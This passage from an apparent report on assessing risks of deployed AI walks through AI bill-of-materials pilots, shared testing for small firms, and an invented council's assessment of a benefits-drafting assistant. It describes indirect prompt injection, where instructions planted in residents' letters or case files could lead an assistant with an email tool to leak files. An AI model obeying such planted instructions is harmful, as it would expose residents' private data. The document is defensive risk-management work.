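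According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report calls its three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so it cannot show how common such use is. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is true, but testing has the same limits for American models.

### Trying out an AI bill of materials

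One of the report's 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), a list of the components in an AI product, including the model and its origins. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot's model from an accurate list.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots of the idea by a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. In the first, the researchers designed a form with ten categories of information, including training, testing and limits on use. They found that many answers depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and that filling in the form by hand was unsustainable at scale. A complete form also didn't mean anyone understood the model's security.

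The second pilot covered the laboratory's own AI platform and Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the form's questions required information that the publisher had never released. The pilot team concluded that the form should accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and should record each answer's source and how much confidence it deserves. They also recommended separate questions for developers and deployers, because a deployer cannot answer questions about training data.

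For the third pilot, Nathanson and colleagues replaced many of the questions with automatic checks and tried these on an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. The checks blocked a file in an unsafe format and detected a single-byte change in another. But they covered only the model itself, not retrieval or tools, where much of the risk of indirect prompt injection arises. The file checks also require a copy of the model, so they would suit DoorDash's downloaded models but not a service reached through an API.

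These pilots come from one well-staffed laboratory, which published no comparison of harm before and after, but they are still useful evidence about workload. If specialists found it unsustainable to complete the forms by hand, a company with less expertise, such as a furniture retailer, is unlikely to manage better.

### Why surveys cannot show that assessments work

A survey can show what firms say they do, but comparing how many incidents they report may mislead readers about whether those practices help. Suppose monitoring halves the number of harmful failures. In a year, 100 firms without monitoring have 100 failures and notice 20, while 100 firms with monitoring have 50 and notice 40. The firms with monitoring would report twice as many incidents despite having half as many failures.

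Firms may also monitor their most dangerous systems most closely, which would make monitoring look harmful even if every firm noticed every failure. A better study would have the same outside team check a random sample of outputs from every firm, before and after some of them introduced monitoring. If the researchers chose at random which firms introduced it first, they could be more confident that monitoring caused any improvement.

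### Small deployers and shared testing

A furniture shop with 20 staff usually can't employ people to test models, as a bank can. It would need someone to write test questions, grade the answers and repeat the work whenever the model changed. Testing for prompt injection also requires skilled attackers. The model provider has little reason to answer detailed questions from such a small customer.

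The AI Act makes only limited allowances for small companies. A small builder of high-risk systems can use simplified technical documentation and scale its quality management system to its size, but its systems must reach the same level of protection. This is reasonable from the point of view of the people affected, since a bad ranking harms a job applicant as much whether the tool's maker has ten employees or 10,000.

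Sharing the tests could make the work affordable. Suppose 500 retailers use the same assistant from one software firm. If each paid 20,000 euros for a test by skilled attackers, the total would be 10 million euros. One thorough test for 200,000 euros, plus 2,000 euros per retailer to check the assistant's answers about that retailer's policies, would cost 1.2 million. The shared test could also be far more demanding than any a single retailer could buy.

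Governments have begun to support parts of this. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with specialist testers. The FCA runs two testing schemes for financial firms, AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on both for examples of good and poor practice. The House report recommends that the US government systematically evaluate Chinese models, which would spare companies from repeating the same basic tests. Article 15 of the AI Act directs the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods.

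Shared testing has two main weaknesses. A test of the common model or software cannot show whether one shop's assistant misreads that shop's returns policy, so each deployer still needs a small test of its own. A gap in the shared test could also leave all 500 retailers exposed to an attack that some of them might have found by testing separately. Using more than one testing team and keeping some test cases private would reduce this risk.

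The software firm is probably the best organiser for the furniture retailers. It already has contracts with all 500, controls most of the system they share and can spread the cost through its prices. But it has an interest in a favourable result, so the retailers should ask for an outside tester and a summary of the failures as well as the final score.

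## A risk assessment worked through from start to finish

A city council wants an AI assistant to read residents' letters about benefits, look up the rules, draft decisions for its officers and send email. The council, its test results and its costs are invented, but a real organisation could follow the same steps. The assessment leads to a limited trial of the drafting but rules out the email tool, even though testers failed to hijack the assistant in 300 attempts.

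The council takes ten steps:

1. Describe the use and the council's legal role.
2. Trace who can write each piece of text that reaches the model.
3. List the risks that come with the model.
4. Ask the model provider for information.
5. Record every answer, refusal and gap, and grade the evidence.
6. Test the system.
7. Add compensating controls.
8. Estimate the residual risk.
9. Decide.
10. Set the events that will reopen the assessment.

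The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* sets out a similar sequence for public bodies, which identify and assess risks, then treat, monitor and report on them.

### The use and the legal role

The council decides 40,000 applications a month for benefits such as housing support and home care. For each one, the assistant would receive the resident's letter and case file, along with the relevant rules, and draft a decision with reasons. An officer would correct the draft and sign it. The council's IT department is building the assistant on a hosted model, so the council is both integrator and deployer.

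The assistant is probably high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give a very similar example, a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't alter a system's purpose, so having an officer sign every decision doesn't change the classification. Splitting the work between several agents wouldn't change it either, because the draft also covers linked agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

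A tool that did less could avoid the high-risk rules. The draft exempts systems that only translate applications, or that summarise medical reports for a case handler who then reviews the relevant information. Under the amendments the European Union adopted in 2026, the council would still have to document why the exemption applied. The council decides that summaries alone would save too little time.

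The council must manage the system's risks and state its accuracy because it built a high-risk system. It must also assess the effects on fundamental rights because it is a public body using the system, though the amendments let it refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating material. The council decides to meet these duties from the start, before the legal deadlines.

### Who can write the text

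| Text that reaches the model or the officer | Who can write or change it | How the council treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Two named members of the IT department | Trusted |
| Benefit rules | The council's legal team | Trusted, as long as nobody else can edit them |
| Letter and attachments | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Case file | Officers, but also residents, landlords and doctors, whose old letters are in it | Untrusted |
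| Draft decision | The model, after reading everything above | Untrusted until an officer approves it |

The case file is the easiest of these to trust by mistake because it sits on the council's own computers, but any instruction that someone planted in a letter last year would still be in it. The draft is also untrusted, because the model wrote it after reading a stranger's text. The officer's screen should therefore show the draft as plain text, without links or images that could send information out.

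With the email tool, the assistant would have all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private files, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

### The risks that come with the model

A guide by Standard Intelligence sorts inherited risks into those from the training data, the model's behaviour and the supply chain. For each risk, it advises asking whether the finished system makes the risk better or worse. The council's list includes:

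- **Training data:** the model may be weak in some of the languages residents write in, or biased against some groups.
- **Behaviour:** it may invent facts or rules, or treat identical applications differently. The council adds prompt injection, which the guide leaves out.
- **Supply chain:** the provider may change or retire the model, or mishandle residents' letters.

The council's system increases the language risk because one letter in 15 is in Arabic, Polish or Turkish. It reduces the risk of invented rules because the assistant receives the relevant rules with every letter.

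### The information request

Standard Intelligence suggests asking about training data, the model's design and behaviour, version changes, data handling, and security. It notes that descriptions and statistics of the training data are enough, without the data itself. The guide wrongly cites Article 25(3), so the council bases its request on Article 53(1)(b), and on the Code of Practice if the provider has signed it.

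The council sends six questions about one exact version of the model, each connected to a decision it has to make:

1. How often does this version add claims that a supplied document doesn't support, and how did you measure this?
2. How many indirect prompt injection attempts succeeded in your tests, and out of how many? Did the attackers adapt, and which filters were on?
3. How accurate is this version in Arabic, Polish and Turkish?
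4. What can you change without changing the version name, and how much notice will you give us?
5. Do you keep the text we send, who can read it, and do you train models on it?
6. Will you tell us about new vulnerabilities, and about serious incidents at other customers?

### Recording answers, refusals and gaps

The council grades each piece of evidence. "Strong" means the council or an independent tester measured the actual system. "Moderate" means the provider gave a figure and explained its method, or made a promise in the contract. "Weak" means the provider made a claim without supporting it. "None" means the provider refused or did not answer, or offered something nobody can measure.

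| Subject | The provider's reply | Evidence | What the council does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 2% of summaries, with a description of the test | Moderate | Measures the rate for its own drafts |
| Prompt injection | Refuses, citing security | None | Assumes that attacks can succeed |
| Languages | "Excellent multilingual performance" | Weak | Tests each language |
| Changes | The contract promises 60 days' notice of a new version, but filters can change without notice | Moderate for versions, none for filters | Runs a weekly monitoring set |
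| Residents' letters | The contract requires deletion after 30 days and forbids training on them | Moderate | Accepts the answer |
| Vulnerabilities and incidents | No reply after 14 days | None | Asks for a contract clause and keeps a manual procedure ready |
| Backdoors | The council didn't ask, because no answer could rule them out | None | Lists the risk and limits what the assistant can reach |

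A refusal to answer isn't evidence that the model is bad, but the council can't rely on protection that nobody has demonstrated. So for each unanswered question, it repeats its calculations with the worst plausible value. If the design is still acceptable, the council can go ahead without the answer. If not, it has to find the answer by testing, change the design or decide not to deploy it.

How much a provider's refusal to answer matters depends on the question. If the provider had refused to give its rate of unsupported claims, the council would have lost little, because its own test gives better evidence. The refusal to discuss prompt injection is a strong reason not to use the email tool. If the provider had refused to explain what happens to residents' letters, the council would have had to find another provider or run an open-weight model itself, because no test could show what the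 provider does with them.

Standard Intelligence recommends sending refusals to a senior person who can formally accept the remaining risk. It also suggests counting a pattern of refusals against a provider when choosing a model. Both are sensible, since the team that built the assistant may be too keen to launch it.

### Testing the drafts

Before the test, the council defines a material error as any mistake or omission that could change whether a resident receives a benefit, how much they receive or when they must appeal. To set a limit on these errors, it audits 1,000 past decisions that officers wrote without AI and finds six material errors, or 0.6%, which suggests about 240 a month. The council decides that the assistant must not lead to more than that.

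The council then picks 600 old applications at random and has the assistant draft a decision for each. Two officers grade every draft independently and find nine material errors, a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 2.8%. A random sample contains few unusual cases, so the council also writes a separate set of hard ones. It can follow the example of *LLMs in social services* (2026), for which Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues wrote 770 difficult but realistic questions for benefits caseworkers and had experts verify the answers.

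The council should check a result as good as 1.5%, because its graders may have been too lenient or its sample too easy. Vals AI tests models on 459 questions about SNAP, the US food benefit programme. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, gets 76.93% right, which Vals AI considers well short of the accuracy needed to answer such questions unsupervised. The council's task is different, and its assistant receives the relevant rules. But if 23% of the assistant's drafts were wrong and officers caught 70% of the errors, about 2,800 faulty decisions would reach residents each month.

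The error rate also differed between languages. Four of the nine errors were in the 40 applications in Arabic, Polish or Turkish, a rate of 10%, compared with 0.9% for the other 560. Because there were only 40 of these applications, their true error rate could be from about 3% to 24%. The council decides that officers will handle them without the assistant until it has tested several hundred more. It must also make sure that these residents don't wait longer for their decisions.

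### Compensating controls

The council had already built some automatic checks into the version it tested. Ordinary software calculates every payment, and each draft quotes the rule and the part of the letter it relies on, so that software can confirm that both quotations exist. After the test, the council adds further controls:

- The assistant can open only the case file of the resident whose application it is handling.
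- Officers see exactly the text that the model received, including any text that was invisible in the original document.
- A second officer checks every draft that would refuse or reduce a benefit.
- For one application in ten, officers record their own decision before they see the draft.
- The council plants errors in some drafts to measure how many the officers catch.

Recording a decision first takes extra time, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which it reduced people's over-reliance on AI advice. Explanations could make people rely on the AI too much, but they helped when checking its answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A quotation next to the relevant part of the letter is probably more useful to an officer than a persuasive paragraph of reasoning.

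### How many errors reach residents

In a first trial, a single officer reviewed each draft and officers caught 140 of 200 planted errors, or 70%. At 40,000 drafts a month, the expected number of errors that reach residents is:

40,000 × 0.015 × (1 − 0.70) = 180

Using the interval for the error rate instead of the best estimate gives a range of roughly 80 to 340. The estimate also depends heavily on the officers.

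| Drafts with a material error | Officers catch 90% | Officers catch 70% | Officers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 28 a month | 84 | 168 |
| 1.5% | 60 | 180 | 360 |
| 2.8% | 112 | 336 | 672 |

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) checks its own results in a similar way. It simulates a process in which AI flags possible payment errors and people correct them. When reviewers corrected 60% of the genuine errors the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached their target through AI-only review. When reviewers corrected all of those errors, 21 did.

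Published catch rates vary too much for the council to have borrowed one. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in draft notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to notice, so the council should include omissions among its planted errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded treatment nobody had given. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, but the least experienced left it in. Six people are too few to establish a rate, but the council should still measure new officers' catch rate separately.

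### What happens when officers trust the tool

The 70% came from officers who were new to the assistant and knew they were in a trial. In ordinary use, about one draft in 67 would contain a material error, so an officer might approve dozens in a row without finding anything wrong. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites older experiments in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report and followed its wrong advice almost every time. The council's officers have more time and a different task, but these results show how low a catch rate can fall.

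Switching to a better model might not help as much as the council expects. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts until further checking would take more time than it would save by preventing errors. For this worker, more accurate AI reduces the time spent checking, but the same number of errors gets through until the AI is accurate enough that the worker stops checking altogether. For example, a new model might halve the council's error rate to 0.75%. If officers then checked less carefully and caught only 40% of the errors, 180 a month would still reach residents.

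Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures in AI-written briefs. When the reviewer was told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, but it gives managers a reason not to exaggerate the assistant's accuracy to officers.

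According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The council can improve the interface and make a named officer responsible for each decision. It should also give officers enough time to review each draft. Reviewing 40,000 drafts a month at five minutes each takes about 3,300 hours. If a manager cuts the review time to two minutes, that changes the risk assessment too.

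### The assistant with and without email

The council hires testers who try 300 times to make the assistant misuse its tools, and every attempt fails. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. This bound applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. If the true rate were 1%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeded.

The harm from a successful attack depends on whether the design includes the email tool. Without it, a resident could at most get a wrong draft for their own application, and an officer might still catch it. The council puts the cost of an undeserved payment at 3,000 euros. With the email tool, the assistant could search other residents' files and write to any address, so an attack could leak thousands of files. The council puts the cost of such a leak at 2 million euros. The table is based on the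 assumptions that there are 100 attempts a year, that an officer has a 70% chance of catching a manipulated draft, and that the council switches off the email tool after the first leak.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected yearly loss without email | Chance of a leak in a year with email | Expected yearly loss from leaks with email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 euros | 10% | 190,000 euros |
| 1% | 900 euros | 63% | 1.27 million euros |
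| 10% | 9,000 euros | Almost 100% | 2 million euros |
| 100% | 90,000 euros | 100% | 2 million euros |

Removing the email tool reduces the expected loss more than making the model a thousand times more resistant to planted instructions would. An assistant without email that followed every planted instruction would cost the council less than half as much as an assistant with email that followed one in 1,000.

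The council's assumptions are rough, but changing them doesn't justify the email tool. Attackers would make manipulated drafts look plausible, so officers might catch none of them. At a success rate of 1%, the loss without email would then be 3,000 euros, about 1/400 of the loss from leaks with email. If a leak cost 200,000 euros instead of 2 million, the loss with email would still be about 127,000 euros a year at the same success rate.

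More testing couldn't easily justify the tool either. To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.01%. Showing this by the rule of three would take around 30,000 trials with no successful attacks.

The council doesn't need the tool. Once an officer approves a decision, ordinary software can email it to the address on file, without the model choosing the recipient. Officers would have to write to any new address, such as a landlord's, themselves, but this is a small part of their work.

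### Severity scores and false precision

Many assessors rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Suppose the council rated wrong decisions 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and a leak of residents' files 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity. The scores would be 10 and 8, so wrong decisions would rank higher. If each severity level were instead twice as bad as the one below, the five levels would be worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Wrong decisions would still score 10, but the leak would score 16, so the order would change even though nobody had learned anything new about either risk.

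Descriptions in words are less misleading but still leave room for disagreement. The Australian Government's *Appendix* on rating consequences distinguishes "significant public harm" from "widespread, profound harm". Two careful assessors could easily disagree about which describes the loss of 5,000 case files.

It is better to record the harm itself than a severity score of 4. Six of the nine errors in the council's test would have wrongly refused or reduced a benefit, so about 120 of the 180 errors a month would probably do the same. If a typical household lost 400 euros a month for three months before winning an appeal, each month's errors would temporarily deprive residents of about 144,000 euros. The council can check both assumptions against its appeal records, which it couldn't do with the score.

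The figure of 180 also looks more exact than it is. The range of 80 to 340 includes uncertainty about the drafts, but it was calculated as if the officers' catch rate were exactly 70%. They caught 140 out of 200, which gives an interval of about 63% to 76% for that rate. Combining the worst ends of both intervals gives about 410 errors a month, and combining the best ends gives about 70. This wider range still excludes any change in the officers' habits. The assessment team should give the range in its report to councillors and state that the catch rate is the least certain part.

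The council keeps 1.5% as its planning figure until a new test confirms that excluding three languages reduces the error rate. Only five of the nine test errors were in the remaining applications, which would imply a fall from 180 errors to 100, but the council noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and part of it may be chance. The council also doesn't yet count any benefit from the second officer, because that benefit is unconfirmed too and the second officer might miss the same errors as the first.

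### The decision

The council refuses a design if any of these conditions applies:

- A failure that it can't rule out could cause harm that it couldn't undo or afford, and no ordinary software limit prevents it.
- It lacks information that the law requires, or that neither a test nor a change of design can replace.
- With all the safeguards working, it expects more errors than the limit it set before testing.
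- It couldn't keep paying benefits if it had to switch the assistant off.

The email tool fails the first condition. If the provider had reported only two successes in 10,000 adaptive attempts, the chance of at least one leak from 100 similar attempts would have been about 2%. The council might then have considered a small pilot with made-up files, but it would still have had no good reason to prefer the tool to software that sends approved letters.

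The drafting passes only narrowly, because the best estimate of 180 errors a month is below the limit of 240 but the top of the range is above it. The limit is also uncertain, since six errors in 1,000 past decisions are consistent with anywhere from about 90 to 520 a month. So the council can't yet tell whether the assistant would make its decisions better or worse.

There is some reason to expect an improvement. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, though caseworkers tended to use it less over time. That chatbot helped caseworkers understand the rules, whereas the council's assistant drafts whole decisions, so officers have more opportunity to approve a draft without thinking.

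The council approves a three-month trial with 4,000 drafts a month instead of 40,000. It expects about 18 errors a month to reach residents, with a range of roughly 8 to 34. It chooses applications for the trial at random and has officers handle similar ones without AI. Auditors check decisions from both groups without knowing which group each came from. Lijo recommends blind audits because measuring only the time taken would make careless checking look efficient.

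The trial will let the council find out whether the assistant is much worse than the present system, but probably not whether it is slightly better. The auditors would have to check about 36,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 0.45% and 0.6%. About 3,900 in each group would give them the same chance of detecting a doubling from 0.6% to 1.2%.

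Lijo also proposes dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors. If the assistant saved 12 minutes a decision, a full launch would save 8,000 hours a month. If it also caused 100 extra errors, that would be 80 hours saved per error. An officer could correct a mistake in far less time than that, but the calculation leaves out the harm to a resident who can't pay the rent in the meantime. The council should therefore keep its limit on errors even if the savings are large.

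### When to reopen the assessment

| Event | What the council does immediately |
|---|---|
| It wants to change the model version, host, instructions, search method or tools | Keeps the old version until the new combination passes the tests |
| The weekly monitoring set gives a confirmed alarm | Returns to manual drafting and looks for the cause |
| Officers catch fewer than 28 of 50 planted errors in a month | Halves the number of drafts and gives officers more time for each |
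| A planted instruction changes a draft, in a test or in real use | Stops the assistant and reviews recent decisions |
| The provider reports a relevant vulnerability or withdraws an earlier promise | Repeats the calculations that relied on the old information |
| The rules for a benefit change | Pauses drafting for that benefit until it has updated the documents and repeated the tests |
| Someone proposes a new use, such as flagging suspected fraud | Treats it as a new system and starts again from step 1 |
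| Twelve months pass without any of these | Repeats the assessment |

The new use needs a fresh assessment even if the software hardly changes. The Commission's draft treats a tool that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk in its own right, because a flag can delay or stop someone's payments.

The council calculated the threshold of 28 planted errors caught. If officers still catch 70%, they will fall below the threshold by chance in only about one month in 80. If their catch rate drops to 40%, the council has about a 98% chance of noticing in the first month. It has only about an even chance of noticing a drop to 55% in any one month, so it also checks the total for the last three months. The planted errors have to vary and become subtler over time, because officers who learn to recognise them will catch nearly all of them and still miss real ones.
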